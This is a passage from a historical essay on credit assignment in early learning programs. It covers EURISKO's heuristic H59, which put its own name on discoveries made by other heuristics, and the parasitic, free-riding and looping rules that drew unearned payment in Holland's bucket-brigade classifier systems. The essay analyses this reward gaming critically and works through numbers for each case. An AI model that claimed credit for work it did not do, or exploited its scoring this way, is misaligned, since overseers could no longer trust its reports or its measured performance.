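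Lenat gave EURISKO some means of noticing loops. It recorded the average time and memory each function used, and how much these varied, so it could recognise when a function was running suspiciously long. For the war game, he also typed in a heuristic for detecting endless battles, which predicted a draw if the relative strength of the two sides hardly changed over several rounds.

Timing would catch a single function that never finished. It would be less useful for detecting a heuristic that ran briefly, returned control and put itself back on the agenda, because each run would look normal. EURISKO also had the data to detect that, since the units representing tasks in the war game recorded each time the program worked on them and the result. Johnson's remark suggests that at least some mutants got through anyway, but he gave no number and described no individual case.

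### One witness and no listing

The published evidence for H59 is thin. The journal received Lenat's paper in August 1982 and a revised version in October, so the episode happened before then. He gave the heuristic's number, score and action, but did not print its code, name the heuristic that had produced it, date the run, list any of the conjectures it signed, or say in how many runs such a rule arose. He also did not compare EURISKO's performance with and without H59, which is the only direct way to show that the rule was useless.

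The missing comparison is less serious for H59 than it sounds. Lenat described H59 as acting after another heuristic had found a conjecture, so if his description is complete, H59 could not have helped to find that conjecture. A listing would show whether H59 had a second action that did something useful.

The March printout makes the story more believable because its credit tags held whatever names the heuristics' own code supplied, so a rule like H59 could clearly arise in such a system. The printout does not show that one did, or that false credit ever raised a score to 999. H7's many tags seem not to have raised its score.

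The number H59 is puzzling. In the March run, the heuristics EURISKO went through were H1 to H12 and one called HAvoid. It named new heuristics after their parents, as in H1-1 and H1-2, so a heuristic it had synthesised should have a name like H7-3. A plain "H59" would look like one Lenat wrote himself.

The name H59 may have an innocent explanation. Another version of the program may have named heuristics differently, or Lenat may have given a promising new heuristic its own number. His paper does not always follow the program's naming style. It calls a machine-made variant of H12 "H12′", which the March version would probably have named "H12-1". Lenat also wrote that he started with fifty heuristics for mathematics and later added H61, H62 and H63 by hand for the war game. Since 59 falls between 50 and 61, H59 could be one of the first heuristics the program made. Lenat typed in war-game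 units in June 1981, so H59 would then date from the first half of 1981 or earlier. But this assumes that heuristics were numbered in the order they were added, and the twelve numbered heuristics of March 1981 are hard to reconcile with a set of fifty already in place.

Lenat's story is unflattering to his scoring scheme, which makes it more believable. But it also makes EURISKO look ingenious, and people tend to exaggerate such stories when they retell them. Lenat's own version is fairly restrained on this point, and the word "cheat" came from Johnson a year later.

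### The dispute over AM

The question of how far to trust Lenat's descriptions first came up over AM, his earlier program. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984) argued that AM's performance was impressive but its techniques were obscure, and that such reports gave other researchers a poor foundation to build on. According to Paraprogramming Dispatches' *Some documents on AM and EURISKO*, Lenat's published description used rather informal pseudocode, a mixture of English and programming notation, which led to misunderstandings in the later criticism.

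Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). They attributed much of AM's success to the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. Lenat had already written in 1983 that this fit made AM's success look much more "like a fluke". They also defended the programs' improvised character and suggested that it might itself be a source of power.

That reply is a substantial concession about why AM succeeded, but it doesn't settle the complaint about reporting, because a reader still cannot rebuild the program from the published description. The complaint applies with more force to H59, whose published description is one paragraph long.

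Kenneth Haase reimplemented EURISKO's ideas at MIT in a program called Cyrano. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), he treated EURISKO as a program that changes its own search space by forming new concepts. One of his design principles was accountability, by which he meant an explicit record of what each new concept depended on. H59 corrupted this kind of record in EURISKO. Haase's work is evidence that someone else could understand EURISKO's design, but it did not replicate the H59 episode.

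The tournament victories are better supported, because opponents and organisers witnessed them and Lenat cited a report of the results in a gaming magazine. They are evidence that EURISKO and Lenat together produced strong fleets. But a fleet could win without anyone outside the laboratory knowing which heuristics designed it, so the victories don't help establish whether a heuristic called H59 signed other rules' work.

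### Looking for H59 in the recovered source

For four decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could check the code. When people asked him in later years, Lenat said he had kept no copy of AM or EURISKO. By White_Flame's account, the discovery of the code began with a remark in an online chat on 24 November 2023. In his 1970s thesis, Lenat had given AM's location on the Stanford computers and jokingly listed the files readers would need to steal it. White_Flame searched for those file names and found Lenat's whole collection in the SAILDART archive. The files had been password-protected until Lenat's death, which explains why earlier searches had failed.

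The collection includes AM, EURISKO and files related to Traveller. White_Flame thought at first sight that the EURISKO source might be complete, and noted that the code was dense and often uncommented. A programmer called seveno4 then ran EURISKO "with almost no changes" in Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the system Lenat wrote it for. According to the instructions published with Lenat's code, a user compiles one file, loads the result and starts the program, choosing from 0 to 100 how much it should print.

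H59 appears in neither White_Flame's account nor these instructions. Its absence from the main program file would prove little, because that file would contain the heuristics Lenat started with, and H59 was created during a run. It would survive only if he had later saved the program's state or added the heuristic to the file, and he had little reason to keep it once he knew what it did. Because the names are uncertain, finding a heuristic numbered 59 would not be enough to identify it. Stronger evidence would be code that selects conjectures or concepts by their Worth and adds the heuristic's own name to the list of discoverers.

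Other files in the archive may help with dates and versions. Lenat (1981) made another printout on 24 March, four days after the first, in which EURISKO counted 57 kinds of slot. The second task still has a priority of 825, but its line now includes the phrase "AlmostCertain" and no longer shows a credit tag. A later printout in this format would therefore be of little use for tracking the credit a heuristic receives. The archive also holds a draft, *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981), with sections on known methods of generating heuristics and on their actual structure. Russell Greiner had helped to build RLL, the language in which Lenat wrote EURISKO, so his draft could describe the program from a perspective other than Lenat's.

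The protected code is a more promising thing to look for than H59. If Lenat built it, it was a permanent part of the program, so a version of the source from after the repair should contain it. A version without it might predate the repair, since Lenat never dated the repair and some of the surviving files are from March 1981.

With a working copy, a programmer could also run an experiment that Lenat did not report. They could write a heuristic from his description of H59, give it an ordinary starting Worth of 500, and run EURISKO many times with it and without it. If its Worth climbed towards 999 while the program made no more good discoveries than it did without the heuristic, this would confirm that the scoring scheme could reward such a rule. It would not show whether EURISKO had ever produced one unaided. To test that, someone would have to let the program run for a long time with no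 morning inspections, and then read the code of whatever had scored highest.

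## Holland's bucket brigade: rules that pay one another, 1975 to 1986

EURISKO's heuristics could falsify credit because their own code wrote the names in the credit record. In a classifier system, a rule can only produce a short string of symbols, and a separate part of the program keeps the scores. John Holland developed the design at the University of Michigan from his work on the genetic algorithm, which he had described in a 1975 book. According to Bull and Kovacs's *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, he introduced classifier systems in 1976, built the first working one with Judith Reitman in 1978, and revised the design into its standard form between 1980 and 1986.

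In the 1978 version, a rule's score depended mainly on how accurately it predicted reward, an idea that went back to Samuel. In the standard form, the score is called strength, and the program treats it as money.

### Messages and conditions

A message is a fixed-length string of 0s and 1s. Some messages describe the environment, and others carry intermediate results from one classifier to another. The current messages make up the message list.

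Each classifier has one or more conditions, an action and a strength. A condition is as long as a message and consists of the symbols 0, 1 and #. A 0 or 1 must match the message at that position, while # ("don't care") accepts either. The condition 1#1 accepts 101 and 111 but not 100. Where the action has a #, the program copies the symbol at that position from the message that met the first condition.

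Holland and Burks (1987), in *Adaptive computing system capable of learning and discovery*, a patent they had applied for in 1984, gave an example with two conditions:

if ##100 and 11#11, then #0#00

Suppose the message list contains 10100 and 11011. The first condition requires a message that ends in 100, and 10100 does. The second allows any symbol in the third position and requires 1s everywhere else, so 11011 meets it. The action then puts 0 in the second, fourth and fifth positions and copies the other two symbols from 10100. The result is 10100, which happens to match the first message. If the second message had been 01011, the classifier would have produced nothing.

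The system repeats the following cycle:

1. It adds messages from the environment to the list.
2. It compares every classifier with every message, and forms a new message for each classifier whose conditions all match.
3. It holds an auction and keeps only the new messages of the highest bidders.
4. It replaces the old list with these messages.
5. It carries out any actions that the messages call for, and collects any reward.

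The patent also contains a program of nine classifiers for a robot that finds an object and moves next to it. When a suitable object appears on the left of the robot's field of vision, one classifier posts message 4. Another responds to message 4 by posting message 8, which turns the robot's vision 15 degrees to the left. This repeats until the object is in the centre. Other classifiers then move the robot forward and stop it beside the object.

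### Bids and payments

The message list has limited space, so the classifiers that match must compete for it. Each makes a bid:

bid = constant × specificity × strength

Specificity measures how much a classifier's conditions require. Holland included it because he assumed that a rule that needs more information is more likely to suit the situation. He counted the 0s and 1s in the conditions, which gives 7 for the example above. Bull and Kovacs use the proportion of such symbols, which gives 0.7. The choice matters because, with the constants Holland suggested (for example, 1/4 or 1/8), a count can make the bid exceed the classifier's strength. A count of 7 and a constant of 1/4 give a bid of 175 per cent of strength. A proportion of 0.7 and a constant of 1/8 give 8.75 per cent, or 35 if the strength is 400.

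A winning classifier pays its bid in equal shares to the classifiers whose messages met its conditions. In the next cycle its own message is on the list, and it receives payment from any winning classifier that uses the message. Holland compared it to a middleman who buys from suppliers and sells to consumers. The full update is:

new strength = old strength − bid − taxes + payments received

Payments received include any reward from the environment. Holland's 1985 formula had no taxes, which are small deductions that weaken unproductive classifiers. A later patent, *Method of controlling a classifier system*, describes three kinds of tax.

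Descriptions of the scheme differ on how the reward is distributed. In Holland's paper, all the classifiers active when the reward arrives share it equally. In his patent with Burks, each active classifier apparently receives the full amount. Bull and Kovacs describe a version in which only the classifier that produced the final action is rewarded. If the reward is 100 and five classifiers are active, one that contributed nothing could gain 20 in the first version, 100 in the second and nothing in the third.

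### The steady state

A classifier's strength rises when it earns more than it bids and falls when it earns less. It stops changing, on average, when the two are equal. Without taxes, this happens when:

constant × specificity × strength = average income

Dividing both sides by the constant and the specificity gives the steady strength:

strength = average income / (constant × specificity)

In the steady state a classifier pays out everything it earns, so its bid equals its average income, as *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems* (Smith, 2008) also notes. Its strength is a less reliable guide to its income because it also depends on specificity. Suppose two classifiers, with specificities of 1 and 0.25, each earn 100 whenever they act, and the constant is 0.1. Both eventually bid 100, but the first has a strength of 1,000 and the second 4,000. A program that picks parents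 in proportion to strength would choose the second, more general classifier four times as often, although both earn the same.

### A chain of three classifiers

Suppose rule A responds to a message from the environment and posts a message that matches rule B's condition. B then posts a message that matches rule C's condition, and C's action earns a reward of 100. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids one tenth of it. The example leaves out specificity and taxes.

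In the first trial, each classifier pays 10. A receives 10 from B, B receives 10 from C, and C receives the reward, so only C gains. No classifier receives A's payment, because A responded to a message from the environment. In the second trial, C bids 19, which raises B's strength to 109. In the third, B bids 10.9, which raises A's strength to 100.9.

| Trials completed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
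| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 190.0 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 109.0 | 271.0 |
| 3 | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |
| 10 | 163.2 | 337.5 | 686.2 |
| 20 | 390.8 | 647.4 | 890.6 |
| 50 | 899.4 | 969.6 | 995.4 |

The reward first reaches A on the third trial. All three strengths tend to 1,000. At that strength, each classifier bids 100, and in every trial 100 enters the chain through C and leaves through A. The method is called the "bucket brigade" because payments pass along the chain like buckets of water passed along a line of people to a fire.

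The early rules gain strength slowly even in such a short chain. C passes 900 on trial 21, B on trial 37 and A on trial 51. Holland acknowledged that the reward takes about n repetitions to reach a rule that acts n steps before it. In *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, Wilson (1987) considered the scheme simple but doubted it would reinforce long sequences adequately.

### Why Holland wanted local payments

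Holland designed the bucket brigade for systems in which very many rules act in parallel. Each payment involves only a classifier and its immediate suppliers, so the program needs no record of earlier steps. This avoids the "bookkeeping" of logging every rule that acted before a reward and then dividing the reward among them. Such a log would grow quickly, and because chains of rules can branch and merge, it would be hard to decide how much credit each rule should get.

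The program still needs a record of who the suppliers were. In the patent, it attaches to each message an index identifying the classifier that produced it. A classifier's action determines the message's content but not its index, so no classifier could list itself as the source of another's work the way H59 did.

Local payments can fail to reward a useful classifier because they follow messages, which do not always show what caused a success. In the robot program, no classifier reads message 8, which turns the robot's vision to the left, and the classifier that posts it is inactive when the robot reaches the object. Under the payment rules in Holland's paper, that classifier would pay for every turn and receive nothing, although the robot needs it to centre an object on its left. One of the patent's claims covers a version that also rewards classifiers whose messages go to the output, which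 would help. Without this reward, a useful classifier must post a message that some later classifier needs, as Holland assumed in his own example.

Holland also addressed the slow passage of credit along a chain. A general rule can stay active throughout a plan and so link its beginning to its end. In his example, the steps of going home depend on where the car is parked and what errands there are, but one "going home" rule stays active until arrival. It then receives part of the reward, so on the next trip it passes more credit to the rule whose message activated it. The rule that starts the plan therefore gains on the second trip, however many steps lie in between.

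The ninth classifier in the robot program is another example. It becomes active whenever messages 4 to 7 appear, and posts a message that no other classifier uses. Holland and Burks wrote that it played no role in the robot's behaviour, and that they had included it to show how such a classifier could reinforce the others during learning. Removing it from a trained robot would therefore make it look useless, even if it had helped the robot learn faster. Detecting that effect would require comparing how well the robot learned with and without it.

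### How the genetic algorithm uses strength

The bucket brigade can only rate existing classifiers, so new ones have to come from the genetic algorithm. In an example from the patent, a system has 256 classifiers. After each cycle, it keeps the four strongest and uses them as models for four new ones, which replace the four weakest.

Bull and Kovacs describe a less strict method that chooses at random. A classifier's chance of becoming a parent is its strength divided by the total strength of all classifiers. Its chance of being replaced is often proportional to 1 divided by its strength. The program then alters the copies in two ways:

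- **Crossover** cuts two copies at the same point and swaps their ends. If the cut comes after the second symbol, 000:000 and 111:111 become 001:111 and 110:000, where the colon separates condition from action.
- **Mutation** changes an occasional symbol, perhaps one in a hundred.

Genetic algorithms are mostly used to find the single best string. A classifier system needs a set of rules that work together, so it can go wrong if it breeds rules before their strengths have settled. After three trials of the A, B, C chain, C would have a 60 per cent chance of being chosen as a parent, and A only 18 per cent. If the program had to replace one of the three, it would have a 48 per cent chance of choosing A and a 14 per cent chance of choosing C, even though the chain receives no reward without A. Once all three strengths have reached 1,000, each rule is equally likely to be chosen as a parent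 or replaced.

The genetic algorithm therefore needs to replace rules slowly enough for payments to reach the early ones. The patent's example makes four replacements per cycle, so in 64 cycles it makes 256, equal to the number of classifiers. A takes 51 trials to pass 900, or 153 cycles if each classifier in the chain acts in a separate cycle.

David Goldberg's pipeline controller was an early practical test of the whole design. Bull, in *Learning Classifier Systems*, calls it the first application of Holland's system to a real-world problem, and reports that it had 60 rules and room for five messages. Goldberg described it in the 1985 *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications*, edited by John Grefenstette. The system started with random rules and learned to control a simulated gas pipeline and detect leaks. It performed better with the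 genetic algorithm than without it, and both versions did better than random choices.

Without the genetic algorithm, the controller detected a higher percentage of leaks, but only because it raised so many false alarms. Goldberg's experiment did little to test long chains, because a training program rewarded the controller according to how well each action suited the current state of the pipeline. He also did not report what happened when he removed individual rules.

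### What Holland claimed in 1985

Holland's paper opened the same conference, at Carnegie Mellon University in July 1985. It presents an argument with formulas and reports no experiments of its own. His main claim was that a classifier is likely to profit only if its usual consumers do, so its profitability depends on belonging to a sequence that leads to reward. This assumes that such sequences recur often enough for payments to travel back along them. He also assumed that a new rule's bid is much smaller than the reward, so that a success strengthens the rule considerably.

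Holland also claimed that default rules and their exceptions would emerge automatically, but the steady state makes this doubtful. Suppose a default rule is right in four situations out of five and earns 100 each time it is right. Its average income is 80, so its bid settles at 80. An exception that is always right in the fifth situation comes to bid 100 and wins there. But the default now acts only where it is right, so its income and bid also rise to 100. The exception then loses its advantage, and the default can start winning in the fifth situation, where it is wrong. Smith lists default hierarchies and long chains as areas where performance fell short of expectations, and attributes the instability in both to classifiers' risk neutrality.

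Holland anticipated one way a rule might profit unfairly, by parasitizing another. Suppose a rival to A posts the message that B needs but leaves A's work undone, so that B can act only one time in five. If B bids 100, the rival earns an average of 20. If each rule bids one tenth of its strength, the rival's strength settles at 200 and A's at 1,000, so the rival bids 20 against A's 100.

This supports Holland's expectation that the parasite would eventually stop being a serious competitor. But its strength does not fall to zero, so it could still act whenever the message list had room for low bidders. His argument also assumes that the parasite acts without A. If both act in the same cycle, the case he set aside, A enables B to act, and B then pays them both.

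## Rules that collected payments without helping, 1985 to 1994

In the case that Holland set aside, a parasite and a useful rule are active in the same cycle. The buyer pays both because the program checks only which rules posted the messages that met the buyer's conditions.

### Two suppliers, one of them useless

Once the chain of rules A, B and C from the previous section has settled, each rule has a strength of 1,000 and bids a tenth of it, and C's action earns 100 from the environment. These numbers are illustrative, not experimental results.

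A new rule, F, responds to a message from the environment in the same cycle as B. F does nothing except post a message that C also accepts. C still pays 100, but half now goes to F. A rule's strength settles when its bid equals its income, so B falls from 1,000 to 500 and F rises to 500. B then pays A only 50, and A also falls to 500. F pays its bids to the environment, which supplied its message, so no other rule receives them. The table assumes that F starts with a strength of 100.

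| Trials after F arrives | A | B | F | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 868 | 674 | 361 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 696 | 561 | 451 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 517 | 503 | 498 | 1,000 |

With four copies of F, each of the five suppliers gets 20 and its strength settles at 200. A's strength also falls to 200. If the genetic algorithm picks parents in proportion to strength, it now chooses a copy of F 36 per cent of the time and B only 9 per cent, down from a third before F arrived.

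Each copy of F earns less as the copies multiply, but this does not help B, because B's income falls by the same amount. B and each copy of F always end up with the same strength, so chance decides which becomes more common. If bids also depend on specificity, a more general version of F would settle at a higher strength than B on the same income.

The damage depends on where F gets its input. If F responds to A's message instead of one from the environment, A receives 50 from B and 50 from F, its strength stays at 1,000, and only B loses strength.

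It also depends on whether C splits its payment. Holland described equal splitting as the simplest formulation, which implies that others are possible. If C paid each supplier the full 100, A and B would keep their strength of 1,000, but every copy of F would reach 1,000 too. With four copies, the genetic algorithm would choose one of them 57 per cent of the time. The useful rules would keep their income but lose more places in the next generation than they do when C splits the payment.

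At first, deleting F does not change the system's performance, so F is a parasitic rule by the removal test. It can do harm later by weakening B. Suppose a rival rule, R, moves the robot in a different direction from B and leads to a reward of only 60 by another route. R's bid has settled at 60, so it loses to B's bid of 100. Sixteen trials after F enters the system, B's bid has fallen to 59 and R begins to win, so the reward drops from 100 to 60. C may still act on F's message, but without B's action it receives no reward and soon loses strength.

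Deleting F at this point improves nothing, because B no longer wins auctions. It earns nothing, so its bid stays at 59. The removal test would make F look harmless, although F had lost the system 40 points per trial. B could recover only if the program sometimes let a lower bidder act.

### Being active when the reward arrives

A rule can also receive reward directly from the environment, because all the rules active when a reward arrives share it equally. A classifier that accepts almost any message is active most of the time, so it is likely to get a share.

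Suppose such a rule, G, accepts nearly every message from the environment and is active in all three cycles of the A, B, C chain. When C earns the reward of 100, G gets 50 of it. The strengths of A, B and C now settle at 500 each. If these three rules have a specificity of 1 and G has a specificity of 0.1, G bids only a hundredth of its strength in each cycle. Its strength settles at about 1,670, where its three bids equal its income of 50 per trial. G would then have more strength than A, B and C together, and the genetic algorithm would choose it as a parent more than half the time.

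G bids less than the others, so it can act only when the message list has room for a low bidder. A short list would keep G out, but it would also limit how many useful rules could work in parallel.

The extreme case is a rule whose conditions consist entirely of # symbols. Its specificity is zero, so its bid under Holland's formula is zero whatever its strength. Whenever there is room for it, it acts without losing strength and keeps its share of any reward. Without taxes, its strength keeps growing.

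If G also accepts messages from other classifiers, it divides its bid equally among all rules with a message on the list, whether or not the message was useful, so part of its unearned income goes to other useless rules.

A programmer can't simply stop rewarding rules that are active at the end, because Holland's "going home" rule needs the same reward to pass credit back to the start of a plan. The program can't distinguish that rule from G, since both were active when the reward came. Rewarding only the classifier behind the final action would cut off G's reward, but it would also stop the "going home" rule from passing credit back.

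### Needless links in a chain

A rule can become a middleman between two others. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, proved a result that shows why the bucket brigade would not remove it. In his simplified model, one rule fires at a time and each bids the same fraction of its strength. Once strengths have settled, the bid a rule pays equals the bid it receives from the next rule, and because both bid the same fraction, their strengths must be equal. The same is true of each pair in turn, so every rule in the chain ends with the strength of the last one.

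This holds for a chain of any length. If a rule N takes B's message and posts the one that C needs, all four rules settle at a strength of 1,000, so N is as strong as the useful rules and doesn't weaken them. Grefenstette presented his result as showing that strength measures a rule's expected payment in the next step, which a needless rule's strength predicts as well as a useful rule's does.

Rule N slows the system down. If each rule takes one cycle, a chain of three rules earns 100 every three cycles, or about 33 per cycle, while a chain of four earns 25 per cycle. The rules' strengths do not reflect this difference because the bucket brigade does not penalize delay.

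N also slows learning. In the earlier example, where every rule started at a strength of 100, the first rule in the chain passed 900 on trial 51. With N in the chain, it passes 900 on trial 64. Each trial also takes one more cycle, so the first rule needs 256 cycles instead of 153. An experimenter who saw early rules gaining strength slowly might therefore blame the length of the task, even though unnecessary links in the chain caused part of the delay.

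The result of removing N depends on which messages C accepts. If C accepts B's message as well as N's, deleting N shortens the chain and improves the result. If C accepts only N's message, deleting N breaks the chain and the reward disappears. N then looks essential to a tester who can delete rules but not rewrite them, even though a small change to C's condition would make N unnecessary.

Grefenstette warned that rules are unlikely to reach these settled values in practice, because rewards vary and a rule may belong to several chains. Strengths then only tend towards a common level. This applies to useful rules and needless links alike, so it does not help the program tell them apart.

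### Rules that pay each other

Two classifiers can also form a loop, in which rule X posts a message that rule Y accepts and Y posts one that X accepts. Whenever either rule acts, it transfers some of its strength to the other. If they start with strengths of 1,000 and 200, they move towards about 600 each, and their total remains 1,200. They earn nothing from the environment, but because they never run out of strength, they keep taking up space on the message list.

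A single rule can do the same by accepting its own message. Because it supplied the message, it receives its own bid.

A loop becomes more dangerous if an outside rule pays into it. Suppose C accepts messages from both B and X, and so pays X 50 in every trial. An ordinary rule such as F has to pass its income on to its suppliers, which limits its strength to 500. But X and Y are each other's only suppliers, so only taxes would take money out of the loop. Without taxes, if X and Y start with 100 each, they have 5,200 between them after 100 trials, while B is close to 500. Their bids grow with their strength, and in time they can outbid any rule that pays suppliers outside the loop.

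If two copies of X both supply Y, and Y pays its full bid of 10 to each, Y loses 10 but the copies gain 20 between them. The loop therefore increases the rules' total strength without any reward from the environment. If every rule bids a tenth of its strength, the total eventually doubles about every 16 rounds. The total stays the same if Y splits its bid between the copies.

A designer could ban loops, but some are useful. The program replaces the whole message list every cycle, so a classifier system can remember something only if a rule keeps reposting it. A robot that has to remember which door it came through may need a pair like X and Y. EURISKO's self-triggering heuristics wasted processor time in a similar way, but as far as Johnson reported, they earned nothing by it.

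### Buyers that pay for the wrong thing

In all these cases, a useless rule gets a share of the payment because it is present alongside useful ones. A rule can also earn full payment on its own if the rule that pays it is too easily satisfied. Thomas Westerdale described how this happens in *The Bucket Brigade Is Not Genetic*, published in the 1985 conference proceedings edited by Grefenstette.

Westerdale simplified Holland's design. His rules fire one at a time. The program chooses at random among the rules that fit the current state, favouring those with a higher score, which he called availability. Each rule that fires pays a fixed share of its cash to the rule that fired just before it. There is no auction, and the set of rules never changes.

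In his example, rules always fire in one of three sequences, and only rule e earns a payoff, which is 10. The first two sequences are equally common. The table leaves out the fact that rules pass on only a share of their cash.

| Sequence | Payoff from the environment | Average payment to the first rule |
|---|---|---|
| h, b, c | 0 | 5 |
| d, b, e | 10 | 5 |
| d, f, g | 0 | 0 |

Rule b is followed by e half the time and by c half the time, so it receives 5 on average. It pays that amount to whichever rule came before it, so h gets 5. Rule d gets less than 5 on average because it is sometimes followed by f, which has nothing to pay. If all three sequences are equally common, d averages 2.5, half as much as h, although the payoff always follows d and never follows h.

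The bucket brigade makes this mistake because it rewards a rule for creating the conditions under which another rule can act, and bases the reward on how well that other rule usually does rather than on what happened this time. Westerdale called this a subgoal reward scheme.

A subgoal can be badly formulated. Suppose rule t normally earns a payoff of 100, but its condition also covers one situation in which it always fails. If rule r always produces that situation, t still acts and pays r. When one in ten of t's actions follows r, t earns 90 on average, and r gets the same 90 as the rules that set up t's successes. Westerdale compared r to a subroutine and t to the program that calls it. The subroutine gets paid because it met the caller's specification, and the caller earns slightly less because that specification was wrong.

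Here the buyer does act, which exposes a serious gap in Holland's argument that a parasite would lose its bids because its buyer would often be unable to act. The problem also doesn't correct itself when r becomes more common. If half of t's actions follow r, t's average income falls to 50, but it then pays 50 to r and 50 to the useful suppliers. The strength of r falls with theirs but never below it.

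Westerdale called a reward scheme safe if, on average, its changes never lower the system's payoff per unit of time. He showed that the bucket brigade is not safe in general. He designed a different scheme that rewards rules for the payoffs that actually follow them, with less credit for rules that fired longer ago. It subtracts from each rule's credit the amount expected from the rule's chance of being selected, so a rule whose selection makes no difference to the payoff gains nothing on average. He argued that this scheme becomes safe as the credit fades more and more slowly, because it then matches a population of rule sequences that reproduce in proportion to their payoffs.

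This scheme needs only two running totals for each rule, not the long log of past actions that Holland wanted to avoid, which weakens one of his reasons for local payments. Its drawback is what Westerdale called noise. Suppose a rule leads to a payoff of 100 one time in ten, by chance. A scheme based on actual outcomes gives the rule 0 on most trials and 100 on a few, so it would take about a hundred trials to estimate the average of 10 to within about 3. By contrast, the bucket brigade pays roughly 10 every time once the next rule's strength has settled.

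Westerdale was therefore unsure which scheme was better. He wrote that the bucket brigade "begins to look rather silly", but also that rewarding subgoals seemed intuitively good and was a sensible way to deal with noise. He noted that his version differed from Holland's, which has bidding, and wondered whether the penalties he had added were at fault. In 1989 he returned to the subject in a conference paper, *A Defense of the Bucket Brigade*.

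Westerdale's 1985 paper reports no experiment and no removal test, and it uses "parasitic" only for biological systems. He thought real parasites might be worth studying because they must limit their own reproduction to avoid destroying their hosts, and so in effect pass "cash to the host". The classifier F has no such restraint. If its copies crowd out B, they lose their income too, but F's strength does not indicate this beforehand.

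His argument is still strong evidence that the payment rule itself is at fault. Slow credit can't explain the example of h and d, because the payments are wrong even after they have settled. Too little exploration can't explain it either, since every rule that fits the situation has some chance of firing.

### Slow credit, too little exploration and other explanations

It is harder to draw such conclusions from a classifier system that merely performs badly. One reason is that the early rules in a long sequence can be weak because credit is slow to reach them, even if every rule is useful. Riolo studied long sequences of classifiers in *Bucket Brigade Performance* (1987), and Wilson proposed in the same year to keep each chain short.

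Changes in the reward also fade as they pass along a chain, and Smith concluded from a mathematical model that this effect can be extreme. In the A, B, C chain, if the reward falls from 100 to 50 for ten trials, C's strength drops from 1,000 to 674, B's to 868 and A's only to 965. In a longer chain, the first rule's strength would hardly change, and the rule might go on acting at almost full strength long after the reward had halved. For a while it would look like a rule with unearned credit, although no other rule had exploited anything.

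In Smith's model, a classifier's experience consists only of the price it gets for a message and how often it makes a sale. Neither measures whether the message helped the buyer. F sells at the same price as B and just as often, so it has the same experience as B.

Liepins, Hilliard and colleagues (1989), in *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, asked whether the bucket brigade estimates the merit of rules well enough for the genetic algorithm to work. They tested two variants, both with rules supplied in advance and with rules the system discovered itself. If a system does badly even when given good rules, the cause can't be the genetic algorithm's failure to find them. In limited experiments on simple mazes, a hybrid of the bucket brigade and two other methods did better.

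That improvement is weak evidence about parasites. A maze usually gives its reward at the end of a series of moves, so a method that moves credit backwards faster would help even if every rule were useful. Their abstract describes the problem as one of estimating merit accurately and does not mention parasites. Two years later, the same four researchers wrote in *Credit assignment and discovery in classifier systems* (Liepins, Hilliard and colleagues, 1991) that success depends partly on the choice of representation. A poor representation is therefore another possible cause of failure. If the messages leave out a fact that a rule needs, the rule will make mistakes however well the program assigns credit.

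In a default hierarchy, a default rule may keep acting where it is wrong because of the risk neutrality that Smith blamed, meaning that classifiers' bids don't depend on how much their income varies. This behavior can also be mistaken for exploitation of the scoring scheme. Smith described the literature on default hierarchies and long chains as extensive and recommended starting with a 1989 review by Wilson and Goldberg.

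Too little exploration can also leave a poor rule with a high score. Suppose one rule's bid has settled at 60, and a new rule that would earn 100 starts with a bid of 10. If the highest bidder always wins, the new rule never acts, and the program never learns that it is better. In Grefenstette's model, the chance of winning is proportional to the bid, so the new rule would get one trial in seven. Smith notes that most traditional classifier systems choose winners in a similar way, and that Goldberg added random noise to the bids for the same reason.

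The removal test does not distinguish this case from a parasitic rule. Deleting the rule that bids 60 would let the better one act and improve performance, so the deleted rule counts as parasitic under the definition used so far. Yet it had earned all its strength by contributing to reward, and it stayed in place because the program never tried the better rule.

Hayashi and Suematsu, in *Viewing Classifier Systems as Model Free Learning in POMDPs*, later gave two reasons why researchers had become disappointed with classifier systems. These were credit assignment and the conflict between the strength of individual rules and the performance of the whole set, which parasitic rules exploit. They treated these as separate problems, and the A, B, C chain supports that because, with N in the chain, every payment can be an accurate forecast of the next one while the system earns less per cycle than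 it could.

Tracking strengths as well as performance would help to identify a free rider such as F. If credit is just slow to reach the early rules, they keep gaining strength, and more trials solve the problem. If F is taking half of the payments B would otherwise receive, the strengths of A and B stop rising at 500, and more trials don't help. Deleting F would not change the reward, but after 20 trials B's strength would be back at 939 and A's at 804. Deleting a second supplier that C needed would also send more of C's payment to B at first, but C would then start to fail and the reward would fall.

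## Repairs that kept payment as the measure of a rule, 1985 to 1994

Between 1985 and 1994, designers changed how much each rule paid, which rules shared a payment and when the payment arrived, but their programs still rated each rule by the reward it brought in.

### Taxes on existing and on bidding

In Holland's scheme, a rule that never acts never pays, so it keeps its strength forever. A tax on all rules, whether or not they act, weakens such rules. Suppose the program takes 1 per cent of every rule's strength in each trial. Three rules start with a strength of 1,000, and each bids a tenth of its strength and earns 100 whenever it acts. The first acts in every trial, the second acts in every hundredth trial, and the third never acts. The table gives their strengths just before the second rule acts.

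| Trials | Acts every trial | Acts every 100th trial | Never acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 909 | 366 | 366 |
| 200 | 909 | 157 | 134 |
| 300 | 909 | 88 | 49 |
| 500 | 909 | 58 | 7 |

After 500 trials the idle rule has almost disappeared, but the rare rule has also lost 94 per cent of its strength, even though it received the full 100 every time it acted. If a common rule with a strength of 909 also fits the rare situation, it bids 91 against the rare rule's 6. The rare rule then stops acting and decays like the idle one. A lower tax would slow the decay of the rare rule, but also that of the idle rule.

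The tax also slightly reduces every payment passed along a chain. With a tax of 1 per cent, each rule's strength settles at ten elevenths of the next rule's. In a chain of ten, the last rule would have a strength of 909 and the first only 386.

Taxes limit how much strength a loop can accumulate. In the earlier example, C pays half of its bid into the loop of X and Y and half to B. With a tax of 1 per cent, X and Y settle at a combined strength of about 4,500, while B settles at about 410. Lowering the average of X and Y to B's level would require a tax of 10 per cent, which would also remove nine tenths of the strength of any rule without income in 22 trials.

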